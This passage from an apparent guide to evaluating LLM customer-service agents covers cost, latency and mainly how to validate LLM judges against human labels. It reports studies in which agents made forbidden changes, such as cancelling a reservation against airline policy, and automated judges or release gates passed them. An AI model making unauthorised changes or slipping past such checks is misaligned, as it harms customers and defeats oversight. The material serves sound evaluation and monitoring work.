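| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 3,900 | $2.00 | $0.0078 |
| Cached input | 9,900 | $0.20 | $0.0020 |
| Output | 500 | $10.00 | $0.0050 |
| Total | | | $0.0148 |

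The run now costs less than half as much. If the provider charges 25% extra for writing new tokens to the cache, the total rises to about $0.0167. Errors in recording token counts can also make the reported cost wrong. A program that misses the cached tokens would report $0.0128, and one that ignores caching and counts every token twice would report $0.0652.

Tests can overstate how much caching will save in service. A team that runs 100 cases in a row sends the same instructions and tool descriptions every time, so they stay in the cache, but in a shop with one customer an hour, the cache may expire between customers. It is safer to record new, cached and output tokens separately and calculate the price both with and without caching. Separate counts also let the team recalculate old results when prices change.

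### Latency and slow runs

The refund run took 8.2 seconds from the start to the end of its root span. The model calls took 7.0 seconds of that and the tools took 1.2, so a faster database would barely shorten the run.

Adding up the spans gives the right total here only because the operations ran one after another. When tools run at the same time, the sum is too high, and the correct total is the time between the root span's start and end. Suppose a correct version of the agent calls `get_order`, which takes 0.2 seconds, and then `check_policy`, which takes 0.5, with a model call of 1.5 seconds before each. The agent has both results after 3.7 seconds. If it requests both tools in its first reply and the application runs them in parallel, it has them after 2.0 seconds. Of the 1.7 seconds saved, only 0.2 come from running the tools in parallel, and the other 1.5 come from making one fewer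 model call, which also saves tokens.

The median and 95th percentile summarize run times better than the mean, because a few very slow runs can dominate the mean or be hidden by it. Half of the runs finish within the median time, and 95% finish within the 95th percentile. If 90 runs take 8 seconds and ten take 40, the mean is 11.2 seconds, which no customer experienced. The median is 8 seconds, a typical customer's wait, and the 95th percentile is 40 seconds, which shows that a substantial minority wait much longer.

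Estimating the 95th percentile of latency takes many runs. With only 20, there is a 36% chance (0.95 to the 20th power) that none comes from the slowest 5%. The team should also keep runs that hit a time limit, because deleting them removes the slowest cases. A run stopped after 60 seconds should count as a failure that took at least 60 seconds. The team also has to report latency next to the success rate, because an agent can have low latency by giving up immediately.

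In a conversation with several turns, the root span may include time the agent spent waiting for the customer. In a test with a simulated customer, its duration then includes the simulator's response time. The time from each customer message to the agent's reply is more useful to the shop.

### Retries

When a model call is rejected and retried, latency should include the rejected call, although whether that call costs anything depends on the provider. If a tool fails and the agent tries again, the trace has an extra tool call and usually an extra model call, and the run's cost should include both.

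*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* proposes Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that lets an agent correct a failed call within a fixed limit. It records success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair. This separation is worth copying because two versions of an agent with the same final success rate may differ a lot in how often they need a repair.

Tools that move money need more care. `issue_refund` might time out after the payment has gone through, and a second call would then pay the customer again. But a rule that forbids repeated calls would also reject a sensible retry after a call that actually failed, so the shop should count refunds in the payment service's records instead of calls in the trace.

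Test programs can also rerun a whole case. This is reasonable when the test environment has crashed, but rerunning every failed case and keeping the better result inflates the score. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 96% of the time, because two independent attempts both fail in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2).

### Cost per success

The cost of a run is misleading on its own, because a cheap agent may fail more often. Cost per success divides the average cost of all runs, including the failures, by the success rate:

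| Version | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 80% | $0.125 |
| B | $0.06 | 40% | $0.15 |

Version B is 40% cheaper than Version A per run but 20% more expensive per success. The result also depends on how the team defines success. If a path check shows that Version A skipped the policy check in a tenth of its successful runs, and the team counts those runs as failures, A's success rate falls to 72% and its cost per success rises to about $0.139.

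Cost per success counts only the tokens spent on a failed run. That is roughly right for a program that can detect its own failures and try again, but a shop has other costs when a run fails. Suppose an employee has to take over every failed case, at $4 each. The average cost per customer is then $0.10 + 0.2 × $4 = $0.90 with version A and $0.06 + 0.6 × $4 = $2.46 with version B. Even if B's price dropped to $0.04 per run, making its cost per success $0.10 and lower than A's, it would still cost the shop $2.44 per customer. A wrong refund of $40 would cost more than the tokens for hundreds of runs.

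### Accuracy against cost

A team with several versions can plot success rate against cost per run. It can discard any version if another succeeds at least as often and costs less. Neither A nor B eliminates the other, so the choice between them depends on what a failure costs.

Kang and colleagues provide figures for this kind of comparison. Their system adds a second model that follows the conversation on a flowchart made from the company's policy. Before each reply to the customer, it tells the agent which required step comes next. Both the agent and the guide used GPT 5.4:

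| τ²-bench domain | Success without the guide | Success with the guide | Cost of the guide per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 77.5% | $0.40 | 5.8 times as long |
| Retail | 80.0% | 80.9% | $0.34 | 5.6 times as long |
| Telecom | 38.4% | 86.6% | $0.56 | 5.5 times as long |

Each additional success costs about $1.16 in telecom, $3 in airline and $38 in retail, calculated by dividing the guide's cost by the gain in success. These figures are rough because the researchers measured the retail and telecom costs on a subset of 40 tasks and left out any change in the agent's own token use. The retail gain is also small enough that it could be due to chance. But the differences are large enough that it's fairly safe to conclude the guide is worth its cost for a long troubleshooting procedure and not for ordinary retail requests, unless failures there are very expensive.

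The added delay may matter more than the added cost. The average retail conversation, including the simulated customer's part, went from 34.6 seconds to 193.6 seconds. Caching did little to reduce either the delay or the cost. Although 86% to 88% of the guide's input came from the cache, the guide wrote more than 2,000 tokens each time it ran, and this output made up about 70% of its cost.

### The cost of the judge

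A judge that runs only during testing adds to the cost of testing, not to the cost of serving a customer. It can still be a large part of the bill. Im had three models judge 120 runs twice, once with the policy document and once without, and made two model calls for each verdict:

| Judge | Cost of 240 verdicts | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | $0.64 | $0.003 |
| gpt-4.1 | $3.06 | $0.013 |
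| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.96 | $0.029 |

At the invented prices without caching, the refund run cost $0.0326, so the most expensive of these judges would nearly double the cost of a test. If the shop runs 100 cases five times each, the agent costs $16.30, and the judge adds $1.33 with gpt-4.1-mini or $14.50 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Human reviewers cost far more. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, experts spent 89 hours on 496 verdicts, or nearly 11 minutes each. At $60 an hour, that is about $10.80 per run, or $5,400 for the shop's 500 runs.

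Rule-based checks cost almost nothing to run, so running them first can reduce the cost of testing. Tool-Veritas sends a run to its judge only if the run passes every required check of the facts, and the judge cannot overturn a failed check. If a fifth of the shop's runs fail such a check, this order saves a fifth of the judge's cost. It also ensures that a run with a missing refund fails, however polite its final message is.

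## Scoring quality with an LLM judge

An LLM judge can assess qualities that code cannot, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. Its verdicts are useful only if they match those of people the shop trusts, so most of the work in building a judge is measuring how well they match.

### What the judge receives and returns

A judge is an ordinary model call. The prompt contains the material to assess, the criteria and the required answer format, and the test program reads the verdict from the reply.

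Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, publish the full prompt of a judge for agents that operate a simulated iPhone. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, receives:

- the user's request
- every action the agent took, with screenshots, and its final message
- the user's true preferences, plus details of the request that the agent could learn only by asking
- the time on the phone during the run, which settles what "tomorrow" meant
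- a numbered list of criteria

The judge returns true or false for each criterion, with an explanation. It is prompted to pass a criterion only on clear evidence, and to apply the criterion's literal wording even if the user's request seems to require more or less.

A judge for the shop would likewise need the test's fixed date, the order record and the refund policy to determine whether a refusal was correct. *AI Evals* recommends giving each judge only the parts of the trace that its criterion needs, because irrelevant text can make its verdicts worse. A team can find out what a judge needs by removing one piece at a time and checking whether its agreement with human labels changes.

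### Pass/fail, graded and pairwise verdicts

| Form | Question about a refusal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Did the agent give the customer the correct reason? | Pass or fail |
| Graded | How well did the agent explain the refusal? | 1 to 5 |
| Pairwise | Which of these two replies explains the refusal better? | A, B or tie |

*AI Evals* recommends pass/fail judgements over rating scales. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, they choose middle values to avoid hard decisions, and a team needs more examples to detect a change in an average rating. Using several pass/fail criteria can still show gradual progress, for example when an agent goes from including three of five required facts to including four.

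A graded scale works better if each point has its own meaning. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used judges to grade agents' reports on hacked computers. A report could earn up to three points for each problem on the computer, depending on whether the agent found it, gave enough evidence and identified the cause. This is close to adding up three pass/fail criteria. The study used three judges from different companies, and any two gave identical scores 72% to 75% of the time.

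Pairwise verdicts work well for comparing two versions of an agent, but the better of two replies can still be unacceptable. The verdict can also depend on which reply comes first. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. They counted how often reversing the order changed the preference. They also counted how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, since a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

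When all six answers came from the same model, even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Two versions of one agent often produce replies about as similar as these. Feng and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency arises because judges apply different standards to different pairs. Having the judge write explicit criteria first reduced the order effect by 16.1% and the ranking contradictions by 11.0%. But both measures test consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on both.

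### References and separate criteria

Judging is easier when the test case includes a reference, which is a statement of the correct outcome. If the reference states that the agent should refuse a refund because the lamp arrived 60 days ago, the judge only has to compare the agent's reply with that statement instead of applying the refund policy itself. Live traffic has no references, so a judge that will also score it needs separate validation without them.

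A single score for overall quality doesn't show what went wrong. According to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is to ask one judge to catch too many kinds of error, and a separate judge for each kind is easier to align with human labels. A team that wants one number can report the share of runs that pass every criterion, as long as it also reports the result for each criterion.

### A rubric for the refund agent

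*AI Evals* advises reading traces before writing a detailed rubric, because people's idea of a good result changes as they see examples, and a checklist can blind them to problems that it doesn't mention. After reading some runs, the shop might settle on this:

| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The agent tells the customer whether the shop will refund the order | The answer is missing, ambiguous or different from what the agent did |
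| Reason | A refusal names the policy rule that applies to this order | A refusal gives no reason or a wrong one |
| Support | Every date, amount and promise agrees with a tool result or the policy | At least one has no support or contradicts them |
| Questions | The agent asks only for facts that it needs and cannot look up | The agent asks for something it already has or can look up |

The second criterion does not apply to approved refunds, so the shop should leave those runs out of its pass rate instead of counting them as passes.

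The refund run passes the other three criteria, since the agent paid the money back and told the customer it was on its way. If the agent had promised a card refund by tomorrow, the run would have failed the support criterion, because the policy gives three working days. The missing `check_policy` call isn't in the rubric because a rule-based check already catches it.

### Validating the judge against human labels

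Validation compares the judge's verdicts with those of a person who knows the product well. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure, used as follows:

1. The expert marks each example as pass or fail.
2. The team sets aside 10% to 20% of the examples for possible use in the judge's prompt, and divides the rest equally into a development set and a test set.
3. The team runs the judge on the development set, reads the disagreements and corrects the cause, which may be a vague criterion, missing context or a wrong label. It repeats this until the results are good enough.
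4. The team runs the finished judge on the test set, which has not influenced any of its choices.

The expert should not see the judge's verdict before labelling, because labels biased towards the verdict make the judge look better than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict and so biased the labels towards it.

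The final report should give the judge's recall and specificity. Recall is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. If people find 10 failures and the judge flags eight of them, its recall is 80%. If it passes 95 of 100 good runs, its specificity is 95%.

Both the development set and the test set should have 30 to 50 failures and the same number of passes. Failures are usually rarer than passes, so the team has to search for them. This doesn't by itself distort recall or specificity, because recall is calculated only from failures and specificity only from passes. But if the team collects only obvious failures, recall will look too high. Samples this small also make the estimates imprecise. With 40 failures and a measured recall of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about 12 percentage points either way.

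According to *AI Evals*, most companies need only one expert to do the labeling. If several people label, they should work independently, then discuss their disagreements, because these often reveal an unclear criterion. Human verdicts were also inconsistent for about a third of pairs in the hardest comparisons by Feng and colleagues, who conclude that human labels may not be a reliable standard. That concern is reasonable for choosing between two similar essays, but a person with the order record and the policy should find it much easier to decide whether a refund date is correct.

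### Why raw agreement misleads

If 90% of runs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. People pass 90% of the runs and the judge passes 100%, so *pₒ* = 0.9 and *pₑ* = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

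The table compares this judge with two others on runs of which 10% are failures:

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0% | 100% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Cautious about flagging | 40% | 98% | 92.2% | 0.47 |
| Quick to flag | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 0.59 |

The cautious judge has the highest raw agreement but misses 60% of the failures. The quick judge catches 90% of them but has the same raw agreement as the judge that passes everything.

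Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common failures are. If half of the runs were failures, the cautious judge's kappa would fall from 0.47 to 0.38, even with the same recall and specificity. A kappa from a test set with many added failures therefore doesn't apply to ordinary runs. Recall and specificity also show which kind of mistake the judge makes, which matters if a missed failure costs the shop $40 and a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time.

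### A large comparison of judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as pairwise judges on three public benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers, including ties. JudgeBench tests whether the judge can identify the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench tests whether it can tell a preferred answer from a rejected one.

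| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 33.8–41.3 |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 8.1–38.5 |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 5.9–21.3 |

Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement on MT-Bench overstates the judges' real discrimination by 33 to 41 points. Raw agreement does overstate it, but chance explains only part of the difference. Their raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while kappa covers all three labels. If chance agreement is about one third, as they estimate, a judge that agreed with people on 85% of all pairs would have a kappa of about 0.78. The best judge's kappa of 0.51 implies agreement on only about 67% of pairs. The treatment of ties therefore probably accounts for roughly half of that judge's difference.

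The ranking of judges also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places between two of the benchmarks. Many MT-Bench scores were so close that small differences changed the order, but Llama's kappa fell substantially, from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on JudgeBench. A shop therefore can't assume that a judge with a high public ranking will do well on refunds.

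Some judges were very consistent when they judged the same prompts again, but biased towards one position. The study presented each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first answer about half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from half, and reversing the order changed its verdict on 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Yet its verdicts on repeated prompts were almost identical, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern less strongly. By contrast, reversing the order changed only 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on JudgeBench.

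A team that uses a judge to compare two replies should run the comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same reply wins both times. This check doesn't apply to a pass/fail judge that sees one run at a time, but repeating that judge's prompt still doesn't test whether its verdicts are right.

Verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, was very small. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge, whereas studies from 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to such effects. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a correlation and the other a share of variance. A correlation also can't separate a preference for length from a real difference in quality. A more direct test is to add a polite but empty paragraph to replies that should fail and see whether any then pass.

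The study used only one prompt, with the models' built-in reasoning turned off or limited where possible, so its figures may not hold for a judge with a detailed rubric and reasoning turned on.

### Higher agreement on narrow criteria

Judges can agree with people much more closely when the criteria are narrow. Ning and colleagues had people label 100 agent runs and compared the labels with the judge's verdicts:

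| Level | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Single criterion | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| Whole task, which passes only if every criterion does | 97.0% | 0.94 |

Kappa is close to raw agreement here, which would not happen if nearly all the runs had the same label. Agreement on whole tasks can be higher than on single criteria because a disputed criterion doesn't change the result if the agent failed another one.

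The judge was given the user's true preferences and the details of the request, so it typically only had to check facts, such as whether the agent had booked a table for three at 7:30. Only one person labelled each run, so the study does not show how often two people would have agreed. The result is good evidence for using LLM judges to check specific facts against a reference, but much weaker evidence for using them to judge tone or helpfulness.

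Wang and colleagues found similar agreement on graded scores. A security expert who had not seen the judges' scores graded 10 agents' results on each of 60 checkpoints. The weighted kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.94, which is easier to reach than the same value of ordinary kappa because the weighting penalises small disagreements much less than large ones.

### Correcting the measured failure rate

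A judge with known error rates can still give a usable estimate of how often the agent fails. Let *θ* be the true failure rate, *r* the judge's recall, *s* its specificity and *p* the share of runs that it flags. The flagged runs consist of real failures that the judge caught and good runs that it flagged by mistake:

*p* = *rθ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

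*θ* = (*p* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for LLM judges.

Suppose the shop's judge has a recall of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 10% of runs. The estimated failure rate is (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.38, or about 21%, which is more than twice the raw figure of 10%. In 1,000 runs, there would be about 211 failures. The judge would flag 84 of them, plus 16 of the 789 good runs, for a total of 100.

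A judge's raw figure can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the failure rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out. For this judge, that rate is about 3%. If only 1% of runs failed, the judge would flag about 2.4%, and most of those would be successful runs. So as an agent improves, the same judge can go from understating the failure rate to overstating it.

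The correction applies only to the overall rate. It doesn't identify the 127 failures the judge missed, so developers who want to fix them still need a judge with better recall.

### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, *r* + *s* − 1, measures how well the judge separates failures from good runs. If it is 0, the judge flags the same share of both, and its verdicts contain no information. If it is close to 0, a small error in any of the inputs causes a large error in the result.

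The formula can give impossible values. If the shop's judge flagged only 1% of runs, fewer than its expected false alarms, the estimated failure rate would be −2.6%. Negative estimates also occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where one dataset had only three labelled examples of titles that weren't in the catalogue. One of the judge's two error rates was estimated from those three examples, and three of the four corrected results were below zero.

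Recall and specificity are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. If *n* is the number of test runs, *m₁* the number of labelled failures and *m₀* the number of labelled good runs, the variance is approximately

Var(*θ*) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m₀* + *θ*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m₁*] / (*r* + *s* − 1)²

With 500 test runs, 50 labelled failures and 50 labelled good runs, the shop's estimate of 21% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13 percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues recommend adjusting the interval for small samples, which gives a range of about 3% to 33%. If the shop ignored the judge's errors, it would wrongly report 10%, with a misleadingly narrow interval of less than 3 points either way.

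By the simpler formula, even an unlimited number of test runs would narrow the interval only from ±13 to ±11 points, because the labels are the main source of uncertainty. A judge with a recall of 0.90 would narrow the interval to about ±6 points with the same number of labels.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

The correction is most dangerous when a team compares two versions but has measured the judge's error rates on only one of them. Suppose versions A and B both fail 20% of the time, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 for both. Its recall is 0.80 for A but only 0.60 for B, perhaps because B describes its mistakes more smoothly. The judge flags 20% of A's runs and 16% of B's. If the team corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on A, it correctly estimates a 20% failure rate for A but gets about 15% for B, and concludes that B is better.

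*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge's value of *r* + *s* − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

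Fiedler got the most reliable results by using PPI++ with separate labels for each model. PPI++ refines the prediction-powered inference used in *ARES* and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when the judge is poor. In the biology case it put Gemma ahead, but the estimated lead of 14.9 points was still far too large.

According to Lee and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid if failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test, as long as the judge's recall and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can become biased in that situation. The shop can therefore add failures to the labelled set it uses for Rogan–Gladen, but should label a random sample of each version's runs for prediction-powered inference. Rogan–Gladen still requires some labels from each version to check that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

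### Judge panels

Using several judges can offset individual quirks. Feng and colleagues found that panels of judges improved consistency by up to 15%. In *SecRespond*, the GPT judge was stricter than the Claude and Gemini judges, and averaging their scores reduced the effect of any one judge's strictness.

Whether a vote helps depends on how good the judges are. The table assumes that three equally good judges make mistakes independently:

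| Rule | Recall if each judge has 0.80 | Recall if each judge has 0.40 | Specificity if each judge has 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| At least two of three flag the run | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.999 |
| At least one of three flags the run | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

If each judge misses most failures, a majority vote misses even more. Flagging a run whenever any of three judges flags it raises recall but roughly triples the false alarms. Judges often make the same mistakes, so the gains are usually smaller than they would be if the judges' errors were independent. A panel of three also costs about three times as much as one judge, and the team has to validate the panel's final verdict as well as the individual judges.

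### Sharing a model family with the agent

A judge may favour output from its own model family (self-preference bias). The effect seems to be small for narrow criteria. None of the three judges in *SecRespond* gave noticeably higher scores to its own family. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it assessed. Its average error was almost the same for that model (−0.041) as for the other three (−0.039), though the judge was not told which model had produced each title.

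However, an average error can hide many mistakes. That judge made 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, and most of them cancelled out. A team should therefore compare recall and specificity separately for each model family.

*AI Evals* says it is usually fine to use the same model as agent and judge if the judge agrees well with human labels. This is reasonable for a pass/fail criterion with a reference. Without a reference, the model may misread the policy the same way in both roles, which is probably a bigger risk than the judge favouring its own output. Human labels will reveal this only if they cover cases where the misreading changes the outcome, so the shop should label some runs close to the 30-day limit.

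### Changing the judge

A new judge model or an edited judge prompt can change scores even when the agent stays the same. In *SkillForgeBench*, scores changed with a new judge model. The shop should request a fixed model version where one is available, and regularly run the judge on the labelled set to detect unannounced changes by the provider.

As Fiedler points out, a team that replaces its judge can measure the new judge's error rates on the existing labelled examples, without collecting new human labels. But if the team tries ten judges on the test set and keeps the best one, that judge's result will be partly luck. The team should choose the judge on the development set and use the test set only for the final check.

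Scores from the old and new judges are not comparable. If the old judge passed 85% of version A's runs and the new judge passes 80% of version B's, the shop can't tell whether the agent got worse or the judge got stricter. To compare the two versions, it has to run the new judge on version A's stored traces too.

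## What LLM judges miss in agent runs

An LLM judge can agree closely with people about one narrow fact and still pass an agent that made a serious mistake. The mistake may not appear in what the judge reads, or the judge's criteria may not cover it. Four studies from 2026 looked for such misses by comparing judges' verdicts with stronger evidence about the same runs, such as human labels, the final database or faults the researcher had planted.

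### Forbidden changes that the judge passed

Im ran agents on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, with two agent models, four arrangements of safeguards and three attempts each, for 2,160 runs. The judge, gpt-4.1-mini, scored every run twice. It received the customer's situation, the conversation and the tool calls, but no reference or policy.

The judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and these made up nearly all the disagreements.

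Benchmarks can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any automatic verdict. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when it should not have. In one case, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it to, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 runs in the main experiment, which shortened long transcripts, and 10 of them when it received the full text.

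Im then tried larger judges on the same 120 runs, with full transcripts. The last column covers the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct in every respect:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
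| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule comparing expected and observed writes | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the two weaker judges. It made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter with good and bad runs alike, so the judge caught every forbidden change but marked most of the correct runs as failures.

Some of those 40 failures may reflect a difference in standards. The annotators had often disagreed about policy compliance, so they decided to judge it by the final state and ignore missteps that the agent later corrected. A judge with the whole policy may have counted those missteps, and Cao and colleagues found that many runs with a correct database contain real violations. Even with this standard, the annotators' kappa for policy compliance was only 0.31. A shop that gives its judge the policy should therefore also specify whether a corrected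 mistake counts as a failure.

### Comparing expected and observed writes

The rule in the table passes a run if the reference solution and the trace both contain a successful write, or if neither does.

The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it could hardly have missed them, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if it contained a write that the reference did not expect. A more informative test is the 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task required a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

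Im also weighted the 120 runs to represent all 2,160 and compared each evaluator's verdicts with the annotators' on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The benchmark's scoring agreed with the annotators 81.8% of the time, the rule 76.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy 73.7%, and the original judge 58.4%. The gap between the rule and GPT-5.6 Sol is small enough to be chance, so the rule, which costs nothing to run, did about as well as the best judge.

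In the shop, the rule would fail a run that refunded the 60-day lamp. It would pass the original refund run, because the task called for a refund and one occurred.

For live services, which have no reference solution, Im suggests deciding in advance whether each type of request should lead to a write. This is too coarse for the shop, which should grant some refund requests and refuse others. The shop would have to work out the expected result from the delivery date in the order record. That is easy for a 30-day limit, but much harder when the policy depends on a judgement, such as whether the customer caused the damage.

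### A release gate that did not read its judge

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent was in live use, but a program generated the customer messages in the test conversations. People read the transcripts and compared their findings with those of the release gate, the automatic check that could block a version from release.

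In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that the reviewers found (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate flagged none of the conversations. The Rogan–Gladen correction has no signal to correct when a gate flags nothing, so the team could not have estimated the true failure rate without human review.

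The gate missed the defects because the team had built it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed assertion. An LLM judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug, but the gate did not use the scores or the notes.

The gate passed all 220 conversations in the set, but the judge had written a bug note on 125 of them. A keyword search showed that 114 of the notes described trouble with the cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The rubric had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

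The 0 of 23 therefore measures the gate, not the judge's ability to notice defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often did notice them, which is plausible, but they did not check how many of its notes were right. Two people independently read 80 conversations and found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them, whereas the judge wrote notes on 57% of its conversations. People miss defects too, but the gap is large enough that many of the notes may have been false alarms. A team should measure how often such notes are false alarms before letting them block a release.

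### Failures that span several turns

Many of the defects in the coffee study are visible only to someone who compares different parts of a conversation:

| Failure | What a reviewer has to compare |
|---|---|
| The agent replies in the wrong language | One message and its reply |
| The cart contains an item nobody ordered | The customer's requests, the tool calls and the cart |
| The agent places an order without a clear confirmation | The agent's proposal, the customer's answer and the order call |
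| "Confirm my order" leads to the wrong order | The confirmation and a proposal several turns earlier |
| The agent keeps trying to hand over to a person after the customer says "never mind" | The whole session |

In one test, a customer asked for the total for a coffee, then asked two questions about caffeine and strength before confirming the order. In another, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm anyway. In either case, a polite final reply could be right or wrong, depending on what the agent had proposed and what was in the cart.

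The shop could have the same problem. Suppose the agent offers to refund the lamp, and the customer asks about return postage for a rug and then writes "OK, go ahead". Refunding the rug would be a mistake, but a judge that reads only the last exchange cannot determine which item the customer meant.

Zhang and colleagues say the judge's recall falls as a defect involves more of the conversation, but their evidence is weak. They rate recall only in words, from "medium" to almost none, and most of the judge's notes were about the cart and confirmation problems that it supposedly could not detect. The study shows that these defects got past the gate, but not that a judge with the full conversation would miss them. The researchers suggest giving the judge a record of what changed between turns, such as the cart before and after each message, but have not tested it.

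### Recall without detection

Even a judge with fairly high recall may not be detecting anything. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated refund desk. A script handled each case correctly, then a program introduced one fault into the run and replayed it so that the tool results stayed consistent. The test set contained 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, and 100 correct runs.

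Four of the faults left the final reply unchanged:

- The agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.
- It used an invented product code.
- It paid a refund without checking eligibility.
- It refunded the wrong amount.

The other two faults changed the reply. In one the agent stopped early, and in the other it added an invented promise.

One judge, based on Qwen2.5 14B, received only the request and the final reply. Mohammadi had made each run with a hidden fault from a correct run, and the judge's input was identical for both, as was its verdict wherever it judged both. It therefore could not detect any of the four hidden faults, although it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each one.

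Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, makes this visible:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For all four hidden faults, Δ was 0. The formula is equivalent to recall plus specificity minus 1, calculated on matched runs.

Matching is essential because every wrong refund amount occurred in a case with a restocking fee, and the judge also flagged 10 of the 17 correct runs in such cases. It flagged none of the 50 correct runs where the item was non-refundable, the return period had expired or the order belonged to someone else. An unmatched comparison would give a misleading difference of 43 percentage points, because the judge flagged 76% of the runs with a wrong amount and 33% of all correct runs.

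When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%, but Δ was still 0. A team that tracked only recall would have thought its judge had become much worse, although the judge had never detected these faults.

The shop can make its own pairs by taking a correct refund run and removing the `check_policy` call and its result, while keeping the final email the same. If a judge flags both versions or neither, it has not detected the missing check.

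### Seeing the steps and checking them

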